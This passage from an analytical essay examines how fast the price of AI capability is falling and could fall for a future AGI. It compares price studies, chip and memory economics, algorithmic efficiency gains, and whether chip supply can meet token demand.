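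Reasoning models use many more tokens than the models they replaced, so a study of token prices from those years will overstate the fall in the cost of finished work. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason they found slower falls than Cottier's team. Their other two reasons are that their data start later, after what may have been an unusually fast early period, and include nearly ten times as many models per benchmark.

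But tokens per task can also fall, as they did in Epoch AI's FrontierMath example, and Zhu's index can't capture that kind of saving. Such savings could explain part of the gap between Zhu's 1.7-fold figure and Roodman and Emberson's 13-fold figure, but nobody has measured how much.

Zhu tried to build a price index per completed task but failed. The best estimate ranged from a fall of 0.58 a year in the logarithm of the price to a rise of 0.79, depending on the method and the months covered, and every interval included zero. The main problem was that Artificial Analysis had counted each model's tokens only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to assume the same count for every earlier month. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models that Roodman and Emberson found to be the cheapest way to reach some score over the same period. Zhu says these series can't test the 13-fold decline,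 so people who cite the paper as a refutation of Epoch AI's result are claiming more than Zhu does.

#### Prices on the list and prices paid

All four studies rely mostly on published prices, but large customers negotiate discounts, and any customer can pay less by using cached input or batch jobs. The prices buyers actually pay have fallen faster than the studies show if discounts have grown, and more slowly if they have shrunk. Outsiders can't tell which has happened because most enterprise contracts are secret.

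A list also gives a model that nobody uses the same weight as one that everybody uses. Zhu checked the effect of this for 56 models in 2025, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many providers. With every model counted equally, the quality-adjusted price fell about 7-fold a year. When Zhu weighted the models by the tokens people bought, it fell about 22-fold. Both figures have wide intervals, and the customers of one marketplace probably shop around more than most. Even so, Zhu's own method gives results on both sides of 13-fold when it is limited to models with recorded use. The 40% figure describes the range of models on offer, and the quality-adjusted prices that buyers paid may have fallen much faster.

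#### Contaminated benchmarks

Contamination can make prices appear to fall faster than they have, because a new model trained on the test questions may match an older model's score without matching its ability.

Zhu checked the ten benchmarks that anchor the capability scale. Six of the nine he could test behaved differently for models released in different years. Contamination would cause this, but other changes between the years could too. As in the paper's first version, leaving out the flagged benchmarks barely changed the ranking of the models but slowed the estimated price decline. With the simplest treatment of measurement error, the yearly decline went from 2.4-fold to 1.5-fold. With the treatment Zhu had chosen in advance, it went from 1.7-fold to 1.4-fold, and the uncertainty interval then included no decline.

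A new model ranks above an old one whether it is slightly better or far better, but the estimated fall in quality-adjusted price depends on how much better it is. The estimated rate of price decline can therefore change even when the ranking stays the same, so agreement among leaderboards on the ranking doesn't show that the rate is right.

Roodman and Emberson accept that developers tune models for famous tests, which they call "benchmark-maxxing", but they don't think it can explain their whole result. That seems right, since a 13-fold yearly fall in price compounds to more than 2,000-fold over three years, which would be a large fall even if the estimate were well off. The estimate could still be several times too high for work that doesn't resemble a test.

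#### The most recent year

The evidence for 2026 is thin and mixed. Zhu finds no decline in the average token price between January and July. In *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 post on CatalystNeuro's company blog, Benjamin Dichter uses Artificial Analysis's cost per task and concludes that a given level of intelligence cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier, and that the decline was speeding up. The results conflict less than they seem to, because Dichter measures the cost of reaching a given level of intelligence, and his year includes the big drop of September 2025, which Zhu's seven months leave out. But the blog post has had less scrutiny than the other studies, and a thirtyfold fall is well above the 13-fold average.

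The best-supported estimate is that prices fall 5- to 13-fold a year for a buyer who needs work of a fixed standard and will change models to get it cheaply. The price of a new AGI might fall faster at first, as the prices of other new capabilities have, but the evidence is weakest for the kind of work an AGI would do.

### What the best systems cost

The price of the newest capabilities has risen. Gundlach and colleagues report that the cost of running each benchmark on the model that held the record at the time rose 3- to 18-fold per year. The price of older capabilities can fall at the same time. In their example, inference becomes ten times cheaper, but the next 1% of performance takes 100 times as much inference, so a record score costs ten times as much as before.

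The sample contains only seven record-holding models on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other two tests, which helps explain why the range is so wide. Across all the models in the data, costs stayed flat or rose, even though the price of any given score was falling steeply.

#### How much progress came from spending more

If scores rose mostly because people spent more on running models, a user with a fixed budget would see much less progress than the rise in headline scores. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by estimating the yearly improvement in scores with and without holding the cost of running the models fixed. On GPQA Diamond, among the models with the best mix of score and price, holding cost fixed cut the rate of improvement by about half. A score of 50% would rise to about 79% after a year at the unadjusted rate and about 66% at the fixed-cost rate.

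This result is less solid than people who think AI progress is overstated tend to assume. Holding cost fixed made no difference for the seven record holders on the same exam, and in the larger sample it cut the rate of improvement on mathematics and software by only 15% to 20%. The paper suggests this may be because RL improved models in those two fields without directly making them more expensive to run. The calculation also finds only an association between cost and performance. Newer models tend to be both better and more expensive, and some might have been just as good at a lower cost.

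On the AIME mathematics problems, models that cost $0.10 to run scored about as well as $1.00 models had three months earlier. On GPQA Diamond, however, the best score available to users on a small budget had levelled off by late 2025.

#### Frontier prices in 2026

Gundlach and colleagues' data end in November 2025, and frontier costs have changed less dramatically since then. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.69 per task on Artificial Analysis's index, up from $3.14 for Fable 5. That is an 18% rise, even though Anthropic had cut one of its charges for cached text by 75%. GPT-6 Astra then matched Fable 5.1's score on a later version of the index for less than half the cost, which shows that a rival's release can reverse a rise in the price of the top score almost immediately.

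An index made of fairly short tasks may also miss what people now spend money on. METR notes that spending until a model's score stops rising is a problem if the score keeps rising. On very hard problems, the cost of the best performance then depends on when the tester stops spending.

In 2026, Epoch AI had AI systems work on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős as part of its FrontierMath project. In the run with a fixed budget, it set a limit of $300 or 72 hours per problem, and all its attempts together cost more than $220,000. The $300 cap was about 90 times what GPT-6 Astra cost per task on Artificial Analysis's index, far more than ordinary AI use costs.

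These costs were small by the standards of research. At $100 an hour, $300 pays for three hours of a person's work, and $220,000 pays for about 2,200 hours, or a little over a year of full-time work. The cost of a solution also includes the failed attempts. If one $300 attempt in 20 succeeded, each success would cost $6,000, or 60 hours of work at the same rate, which would still be cheap for a problem that might occupy a mathematician for months. If one in 1,000 succeeded, each success would cost $300,000. When AI works at the limit of its ability, its success rate can affect the cost of a result far more than the cost of tokens.

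### One benchmark from $3,000 to 52 cents

Both trends appear in results on ARC-AGI-1, the visual puzzle test mentioned in the first section. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 per task at high effort. In 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 98% of the tasks at $0.52 per task. On these figures, the price fell by a factor of nearly 6,000 in well under two years, far faster than any average in the studies above.

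The starting price is the least reliable part of this comparison. OpenAI got its best result, 87.5%, by having o3 attempt each puzzle 1,024 times. With six attempts, o3 scored 75.7% at an estimated cost of about $20 per task. From $20, the fall to $0.52 is about 40-fold, and the final score is still much better. OpenAI had not yet put o3 on sale, so neither starting figure was a price that customers could pay, and ARC Prize later thought that the true costs might have been around ten times higher. The price could therefore have fallen by a factor of anywhere from 40 to tens of thousands, depending on the choice of early result and cost estimate.

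The end of the series also has problems. ARC-AGI-1 became one of the most famous tests in AI after o3's result, so every developer had a reason to train for such puzzles. A model can now solve them for 52 cents, but other tasks have not necessarily become thousands of times cheaper. Cottier found that the rate at which prices fall differs by a factor of 100 between milestones, which is a good reason not to generalise from any one of them.

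The o3 case still helps in thinking about an AGI's launch price. The first demonstration of a new ability may use brute force, because the developer wants to show that it is possible and cares little about the cost. For o3, the last 12 percentage points cost about 170 times as much as all the points before them. If a company announced an AGI that cost $10,000 an hour, employers would want to know what it could already do for $100 an hour.

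### The newest models

OpenAI claims that GPT-6.1 Sol, one of its cheaper models, comes close to GPT-6 Astra at about a fifth of the cost. If the two models were equally capable, the cost of that capability would have fallen about fivefold within months of Astra's release in September 2026.

GPT-6.1 Sol may simply be a cheaper model that falls slightly short of Astra, which is a normal part of a developer's range. In September, mid-tier models already delivered 90% of flagship capability for a sixth of the cost, according to Tom's Hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61 to Fable 5.1's 66 on the same version of Artificial Analysis's index, at roughly a third of the price. The last few points of performance have been expensive throughout the period these studies cover. Showing that the price of Astra's ability had fallen fivefold would require finding tasks that Astra could do reliably and checking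 that GPT-6.1 Sol did them just as well. The claim also comes from OpenAI, which sells the model.

The most capable models have also become somewhat cheaper. As of mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 led Epoch AI's capabilities index. Their output tokens cost 20% less than those of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1.

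## Where the efficiency gains come from and how long they can last

Some of the savings behind falling AI prices, such as those from better chips, can recur every few years, while others, such as those from a provider giving up its profit margin, can happen only once. An AGI's price would keep falling for long only if enough of the remaining savings could be repeated. Knowing how a chip runs a model helps in telling which ones can.

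### How a chip serves a model

A model handles a request in two stages. In the first, it processes all of the prompt's tokens at the same time. The chip fetches the model's weights (its numerical parameters) from memory once and uses them on thousands of tokens, so the speed of this stage depends on how fast the chip can calculate.

The model then generates its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip has to fetch the weights again, along with the stored results from processing the text so far. The calculations for one token take very little time, so the chip spends most of this stage waiting for data. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move from memory to the chip's processing units, therefore limits how fast the model can generate text.

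Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives a worked example. It takes Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The weights take up 500 GB, and the rack's memory can deliver 576 TB a second, so reading all the weights once takes

500 GB / 576 TB per second ≈ 0.87 milliseconds

The rack has to do this for each step of an answer, but in that step it can write one token for every user it is serving, a technique called batching. If 100 users share the rack, each accounts for a hundredth of the reading time.

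Each user also adds some work that nobody else can share. With a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000, that comes to about 1.5 milliseconds of calculation and 0.5 milliseconds of reading the user's own notes. The rack can calculate for one user's prompt while its memory is busy with another's answer, so the time for a batch of B users is whichever of the two totals is longer:

time = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds

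The two are equal at about 870 users:

| Users sharing the rack | Time for the whole batch | Rack time per user |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 seconds | 9.2 milliseconds |
| 300 | 1.02 seconds | 3.4 milliseconds |
| 870 | 1.3 seconds | 1.5 milliseconds |
| 2,000 | 3.0 seconds | 1.5 milliseconds |

Going from 100 users to 870 cuts the cost per user to about a sixth. Adding more users after that doesn't lower the cost per user any further, and it makes everyone wait longer.

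This advantage runs out much sooner with longer prompts. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, typical of coding agents, the saving stops at about 130 users. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, Epoch AI estimates that the same chips can generate only a fortieth as many tokens as with prompts of 8,000. These figures assume that every request is processed from scratch, so an agent that reused cached text would do better. Still, an AGI working on a long project would probably need long prompts, which make each token more expensive to generate.

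Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs and found that the chips reached only about 65% of their stated calculating speed and 30% of their stated memory bandwidth. Perfect software could therefore make calculation at most about 1.5 times as fast and reading from memory about 3.3 times as fast. Some of the memory gain is out of reach, because the 30% figure also reflects time that the chips spend sending data to each other.

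### Better chips and shorter numbers

AI chip performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, a hundredfold fall in cost would take 11.5 years if nothing else improved. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, but performance per dollar then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced older ones. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a slower long-run trend, with performance per dollar doubling every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or growing about 30% a year.

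Both trends measure calculation, which matters less than memory when a model is generating text. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that memory bandwidth grows two- to threefold with each generation of chips, while memory latency, the delay before data starts to arrive, has not improved. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Chips' ability to run agents may therefore be improving faster than the 49% figure suggests, though the capacity figures also reflect how many chips people bought.

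Lower precision has been another large source of savings. Halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's speed, and the usual formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Going from 32 bits to 4 makes a chip about eight times as fast. According to Epoch AI, there is little or no room to shrink the formats further, and a number can't have less than one bit in any case. The 49% trend excludes speed gains that come only from using shorter numbers.

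Chip designers could also take less profit. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e chip delivered about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 at the end of 2025. But Epoch AI values Google's chips at what Google pays to have them made and Nvidia's at what customers pay, so part of the gap is Nvidia's margin. If competition removed that margin, buyers would get a one-time gain.

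### Getting more from the same chip

Speculative decoding uses time that a chip would otherwise spend waiting for memory. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. When the guesses are right, the chip produces several tokens while reading the large model's weights only once. Epoch AI estimates that good implementations triple the speed of writing but don't speed up reading prompts, so the overall gain is 1.6- to 2-fold. Most large providers probably use it already. It also helps less when batches are large, because the limit is then calculation rather than memory.

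Engineers find many smaller savings by tuning software to a particular chip and model. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports that Nvidia improved its results on a standard speed test 2.7-fold by changing only the software.

The researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that tuning always runs into a ceiling. He guesses that it might eventually make a system 20 times as efficient as a hasty first version, and perhaps 3 times as efficient as one that engineers have already spent some months on. But tuning can't give tenfold gains every two years for a decade, because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time. Much of the work keeps utilisation from falling as chips get faster and clusters get larger. Byrnes says he is nowhere near an expert and has no experience of training language models, but the argument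 about the ceiling doesn't depend on his guesses.

### Smaller models and shorter answers

Many recent models contain sections called experts and use only a few of them for each token. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, so it needs about a thirtieth of the computation that using all of them would take. This saves much less memory, because hundreds of users together need nearly every expert. The rack still has to store and read the whole model.

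Estimates of how much these mixture-of-experts models save in training vary widely. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares a 2-fold estimate with estimates of 7-fold and 20-fold from two other studies. Both higher estimates imply that the advantage keeps growing with scale.

Distillation may matter more for running costs. Byrnes thinks it is the main reason the compute needed for a given quality of answer has been falling about threefold a year. Distillation can keep producing savings as long as developers keep building better large models to distil. If AI stopped improving at AGI, developers could still distil the AGI into smaller models, but only until those models became too small to do the work.

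Models can also reason with fewer tokens. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath comparison, GPT-5.2 matched an older model's score with about an eighth of the tokens. Nobody knows how much further this can go, but an AGI writing a 10,000-token report would still have to generate those 10,000 tokens and process the source material.

Providers could also lower prices by cutting their margins. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI earns a 50% gross margin on its GPT models. Giving up the entire margin would halve the price, but that reduction could not be repeated.

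### Which savings would be left for an AGI

A saving that providers already use on the day an AGI launches would be part of its launch price, and it couldn't lower the price again. What matters for the wait is how much remains:

| Source | Can it happen again? | Would the launch price already include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips | Yes, with each generation | Only the current generation |
| Lower precision | Hardly | Yes |
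| Larger batches | No | Perhaps not, if few people could afford the AGI |
| Speculative decoding | No | Yes |
| Software tuning | For each new chip or model, up to a ceiling | Only partly |
| Mixture of experts | Perhaps, if the gain grows with scale | Probably |
| Distillation | While better teachers arrive | No |
| Shorter reasoning | Up to an unknown limit | No |
| Lower margins | No | No |

The one-off savings could still be large in the first year or so. Suppose a company launched an AGI at $10,000 an hour, with 100 users on each rack, lightly tuned software and a 50% margin. Larger batches might cut the price sixfold, better tuning 2.7-fold and competition twofold. Together, these would cut the price about 32-fold, to about $310 an hour, without any new discovery. Such savings may partly explain why prices have fallen fastest just after a capability first appears.

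The true figure would probably be lower, since such gains overlap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found this overlap in improvements to training. Measured one at a time, the improvements should have made training 21.7 times as efficient, but together they made it only 7.9 times as efficient. Batching also depends on demand. At $10,000 an hour, an AGI might have too few customers to fill a rack, unless its developer ran many copies for its own use.

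### How much comes from better algorithms

*The Price of Progress*, which found that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, also tries to separate the causes. Gundlach and colleagues looked at open models, which any company can run and sell. Competition should keep these models' prices close to the cost of the compute, so a fall in those prices probably reflects technical progress more than thinner margins. After removing the effect of better chips, the researchers were left with a fall of about threefold a year, which they credit to algorithms, broadly defined to include distillation and better data. If chips contributed about 1.4-fold, competition would account for the remaining 1.2- to 2.4-fold of the overall fall.

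The price data show a sign of that competition. Among models scoring between 40% and 60% on GPQA Diamond, the lowest price dropped suddenly, but the lowest price of an open model did not. A sudden technical advance would probably have made open models cheaper too.

In an earlier, informal analysis, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues estimated the technical gain at about 3- to 12-fold a year, depending on the method. They also noted that savings from competition end once prices fall to cost, while technical savings might continue.

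Many other estimates concern training. The best known, by Ho and colleagues, is the 22,000-fold gain (about 2.8-fold a year) that Thompson and colleagues cite. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed that the gain was about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that Amodei counted some gains twice. For example, a company that buys more chips may lose efficiency because they are harder to coordinate, then recover it through clever programming. The larger number of chips already includes that gain.

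When a more efficient method cuts training compute, running costs fall by a smaller factor. Gundlach and colleagues treat a model's size, and so the compute needed to run it, as roughly proportional to the square root of its training compute. By that rule, a method that cut training compute ninefold would allow a model a third of the size, at about a third of the running cost. If training efficiency tripled each year, running costs would fall only about 1.7-fold a year, and any further reduction would have to come from distillation, tuning and shorter answers.

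#### Why catching up is faster than moving ahead

The highest estimates measure how quickly developers can match an ability that already exists. An informal analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 found that the training compute needed to reach a given score fell 16- to 60-fold a year. The method is not very reliable, and the rate at individual scores ranged from about 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold. For the following year, the analyst forecast a 20-fold fall, with a range of 2- to 200-fold.

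Even so, catching up should be faster than advancing the frontier. Followers can train on the outputs of a better model, which a developer at the frontier can't do. They also know that the goal is reachable, which makes investors and researchers more willing to try, and they may have learned how the leader did it. Measurements probably overstate the speed of catching up somewhat, because later developers have had more time to train their models for the tests.

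An AGI's price after launch would depend on catch-up progress, because developers would be reproducing an ability that somebody had already shown. This favours the view that the price would fall quickly. Under the square-root rule, a 16- to 60-fold gain in training efficiency would mean a 4- to 8-fold fall in running costs, close to the fall in prices that *The Price of Progress* found. The match might be a coincidence, since distilled models needn't follow the rule.

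### Gains that depend on ever larger scale

Progress in algorithms may have depended on growth in compute, in which case slower growth in compute would also slow progress in algorithms. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this by training small versions of three kinds of language model: a modern Transformer (the design behind almost all current language models), an early Transformer, and an LSTM (the leading design before 2017).

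The modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match it at a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much at a better level. But the modern Transformer and the 2017 original improved at nearly the same rate as they were scaled up, so most of the changes since 2017 seem to give about the same efficiency gain at any size.

The paper then extends these trends to a typical training run for a notable model in 2023 (not the very largest) and adds a correction that the industry made in 2022, when researchers discovered that developers had been using too little training data for the size of their models:

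| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale | Does it grow with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352x | Yes |
| Better balance of data and model size | 3.7x | Yes |
| The other changes together | 2.6x | No |

Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,400-fold. The two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. On this account, much of the seemingly steady progress from new ideas came from one older idea, the Transformer, which yielded larger gains as training runs grew. Training compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and that growth can't continue forever.

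How fast algorithms appear to improve also depends on what they are compared with. In one of the paper's examples, a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models gains 63% a year in efficiency relative to an LSTM. But its advantage over an ordinary Transformer of the same scale stays at twofold, so the yearly gain is zero. Extending the 63% trend would therefore predict savings that users of current models would not see.

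The 88% figure is less certain than it sounds. The largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the 352-fold gain depends on extending a trend to training runs far larger than those in the experiments. The total gain is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain Ho and colleagues estimated, so it leaves out some source of progress, perhaps better data. The paper also covers only the period up to 2023, before developers started relying on RL. Forethought suspects that RL depends on scale too, because a model has to succeed at a task sometimes before training can reward it, but finds no conclusive evidence.

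If these findings carry over to inference, they make cheap AGI less likely. Making a fixed ability cheaper mostly means getting it into smaller models, where methods that work best at large scale help least. Using an earlier version of the paper's figures, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute actually grew. At a small fixed scale, it would have doubled every 13 months, and almost all of that gain came from the Transformer.

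But small models have improved quite quickly. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, a small open project called nanochat trained a model for $73 that matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. The cost had fallen about 600-fold, or 2.5-fold a year. Byrnes roughly breaks this down into sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from tuning and eightfold from better data. Without the hardware gains, the cost would still have fallen 100-fold, or nearly twofold a year. That decline is slower than the recent fall in prices, but it didn't require ever larger models.

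### How far costs could fall

Nobody knows how large Denain's minimum useful model would be, but *The Price of Progress* hints that such limits exist. Among the open models in its data, mixture-of-experts models gave the best value at high scores on GPQA Diamond, while ordinary ones were cheaper at low scores. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that each expert must exceed some critical size, so dividing a small model into experts doesn't help. The mixture-of-experts models were also newer, which could explain part of their advantage.

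Suppose that chips improve 1.49-fold a year and algorithms threefold, which makes AI work about 4.5 times cheaper each year, and that the gains from algorithms stop when the model reaches its minimum size. An AGI that started at 100 times a human wage would then take this long to match it:

| How long the gains from algorithms last | Time to a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|
| 0 years | 11.5 years |
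| 1 year | 8.8 years |
| 2 years | 6.0 years |
| 3 years | 3.3 years |

The wait depends much more on how long algorithms keep improving than on plausible differences in how fast chips improve. Without gains from algorithms, the wait would be about nine years even if chips improved by 66% a year, the top of Epoch AI's range.

#### Energy and the human brain

Physics also limits how little energy a calculation can use. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. An H100 does about 10^15 calculations a second on 700 watts, so each takes 7 × 10^-13 joules, more than 200 million times the minimum for a bit. A calculation erases many bits, so the real gap is smaller. Ordinary chips would run into other obstacles long before they closed it, such as the size of atoms, since manufacturers already work at a scale approaching that of single atoms.

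The human brain is better evidence that large gains are possible. It runs on about 20 watts, less than a thirtieth of an H100's power, and can do everything the definition of AGI requires. Its advantage in calculations per watt is very uncertain. Restrepo uses a range of 10^15 to 10^18 calculations a second for the brain, which would make it about 35 to 35,000 times as efficient as an H100.

Leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to one of Epoch AI's figures. At that rate, they would match the brain's efficiency in 11 years under the low estimate and 31 years under the high one. The same page also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which is equivalent to 29% a year and would lengthen those times to about 14 and 41 years.

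The human brain runs on 20 watts, which suggests that AI could become much more efficient, even though it's unclear how many calculations the brain does. If it does an enormous number, chips have a lot of room to improve. If it does relatively few, current algorithms must use far more calculation than intelligence requires. But the brain stores what it has learned in the same connections that do the processing, so unlike a chip, it doesn't have to fetch a trillion weights before each word. Engineers may not be able to copy that at a reasonable price.

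A chip as energy-efficient as the brain wouldn't by itself make AI much cheaper, because electricity is a small part of the cost. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an H100 uses about 7 cents of electricity an hour, while renting one costs around $2 an hour. Energy efficiency matters more for how many chips the world can run.

### Whether AGI would speed up its own cheapening

If an AGI's research halved the computing power needed to run each copy of it, its developer could run twice as many copies on the same chips and assign them all to finding further savings. This process would sustain itself if each doubling of efficiency took no longer than the one before, but it would slow down if new ideas got harder to find faster than the number of researchers grew.

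The pace of efficiency gains depends heavily on whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, because researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to think of them. Suppose a company gets 100 times as many researchers but no more chips for experiments. If researchers can fully replace experiments, and each contributed half of the progress before, research would go about 50 times faster. If they can replace experiments only to a limited degree (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), research would go less than twice as fast.

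In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used a decade of data from four leading AI developers to estimate whether researchers and compute can replace each other. Their basic model implied that they can, but a second model, which allowed for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, implied that they can't. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. That is consistent with either result, since current systems still fall short of AGI.

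Compute would be more of an obstacle if the best methods show their value only at large scale. A small experiment in 2017 would have made the Transformer look useful, but it wouldn't have shown a 352-fold gain. A lab full of AGIs with limited chips could miss a discovery like that, or pass over a method that does badly at small scale but very well at large scale. Forethought points out that this dependence on scale could also mean there are more gains left to find. Training runs will probably be much larger by the time AGI arrives than they are today, and there may be many methods that work at that scale that nobody has yet had the compute to look for.

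This problem may affect research into running costs less than research into better models. An engineer can test a faster way of serving a model on one rack in an afternoon, and AGIs could try thousands of such ideas. They would probably exhaust the savings from tuning quickly, perhaps in months, but those savings have the strictest limit. Finding a much smaller model that could still do an AGI's job would take many training runs, and the company would have to divert chips from paying customers to do them.

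## Whether chips, memory and power can meet the demand

If AGI became cheap, employers might want more of it than the world's chips could run. AI companies already divide a limited stock of chips between customers and their own research, and Epoch AI wrote in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. How long the shortage lasts depends on how fast the industry can add chips and whether it can get the memory, electricity and money to do so.

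### How much text the chips could write

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's newest chips could produce. The estimate covers the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI assumed that all of them ran Kimi K2.6, the trillion-parameter open model from the previous section, and that each user received at least 35 tokens a second.

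With prompts of 8,000 tokens, a rack of 72 GB200 chips could write about 400,000 tokens a second, after an allowance for the usual inefficiencies. There were about 27,000 such racks, so together they could write nearly 11 billion. Another 21,000 racks of GB300 chips bring the total to about 20 billion. Longer prompts reduce it steeply:

| Length of prompt | Example of use | Output tokens a second |
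|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | Ordinary questions | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | Typical coding agents | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | Long agent sessions | 500 million |

Even the lowest figure works out to about 150,000 tokens a month for every person on Earth. But the estimate assumes that every chip is available to customers, although developers also need chips for training and research. It also assumes a fairly small model. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5.5 was significantly larger than Kimi K2.6, and the same chips would produce fewer tokens with a larger model. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out the other 60% of the world's AI computing power.

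Epoch AI expected this capacity to grow about 3.4-fold a year, in line with computing power. Memory bandwidth was growing slightly faster, at 4.1-fold a year. Later figures for computing power are lower. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the total stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but that period includes a surge in sales in 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will eventually slow to about the same rate.

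### How fast demand is growing

Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its products. Most of these were probably input. Epoch AI calculates that Google's models were generating about 130 million output tokens a second if there were eight input tokens for each output token. The newsletter Exponential View put the total for all providers, including input, at about 5 billion a second. The chips in Epoch AI's estimate could have handled all of this with a model like Kimi K2.6, at least with short and medium prompts. But both counts were growing about tenfold a year.

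Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens software engineers would want if they all used AI as heavily as people at the biggest technology companies do:

1. Apple reportedly allows some engineers $300 of tokens a day, enough for about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6.
2. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. At 25 input tokens for each output token, that is about 1 million output tokens per employee per day.
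3. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily.
4. If those 14 million people each used between 1 million and 25 million output tokens a day, they would need roughly 200 million to 4 billion a second.

If demand grew tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, demand would gain on supply by a factor of 2.9 each year. Starting from the figures above, demand would overtake supply after this long:

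| Length of prompt | If demand starts at 200 million tokens a second | If it starts at 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25,000 tokens | 3.2 years | 5 months |
| 128,000 tokens | 10 months | Already short |

The middle row best matches how programmers use AI. If supply grew only 2.5-fold a year, the longest wait in the table would fall from 4.3 years to 3.3.

#### Why the demand figures are weak

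Epoch AI calls all of these measures imperfect. A token count doesn't show the size of the model, so much of the growth could come from small models that write search summaries. Prices also fell. GPT-4o launched at a quarter to a sixth of GPT-4's price, and some of the extra use since then is a response to cheaper tokens.

These counts also can't show that demand has outrun supply, because they cover only tokens that Google and other providers served. If use grew tenfold while the hardware's capacity grew 3.4-fold, providers must have made up the difference by switching to smaller models, running chips more efficiently or using idle ones. Tenfold growth would therefore be hard to sustain without further savings of this kind.

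Much of the recent growth in token use also comes from agents rereading text. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that agents' token use on the marketplace OpenRouter grew 14-fold between February and August 2026, while people's grew 2.8-fold. More than 85% of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts. Cached text still takes up memory, so this kind of growth worsens a memory shortage even when it adds little to the bill.

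#### Who would go without

Epoch AI expects that tokens from the largest models would become more expensive if demand outran supply. Companies would keep those models for work that justified the price, such as programming, and everyday users would move to smaller ones. These users might not lose much, because small models have been catching up with the frontier so quickly that they would soon match today's best systems.

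That would be little help to an employer who needed AGI. Until someone built a small model with AGI-level ability, anyone who wanted that ability would have to bid against the most profitable users of AI for the same chips.

### Capacity for agents

AI chips' capacity to run agents has grown faster than their computing power. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares the two using an index that estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. The test workload has 262,000 cached tokens and about 1,000 new tokens for each request, so the result depends heavily on memory and on how fast chips can send data to each other.

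According to the Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the total capacity of AI chips grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026 (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1). Most of the growth came from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which provided 73% of the world's capacity for agents but only 50% of its peak computing power. By the article's index, one GB300 can do as much agent work as eight H200s, which are from the generation before Blackwell.

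The index measures potential output, and in a test with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved only about half the predicted output. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, which is less than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole stock. The next generation, Vera Rubin, should offer about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300 per chip, a much smaller gain than the previous generation brought.

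### How many copies a training cluster could run

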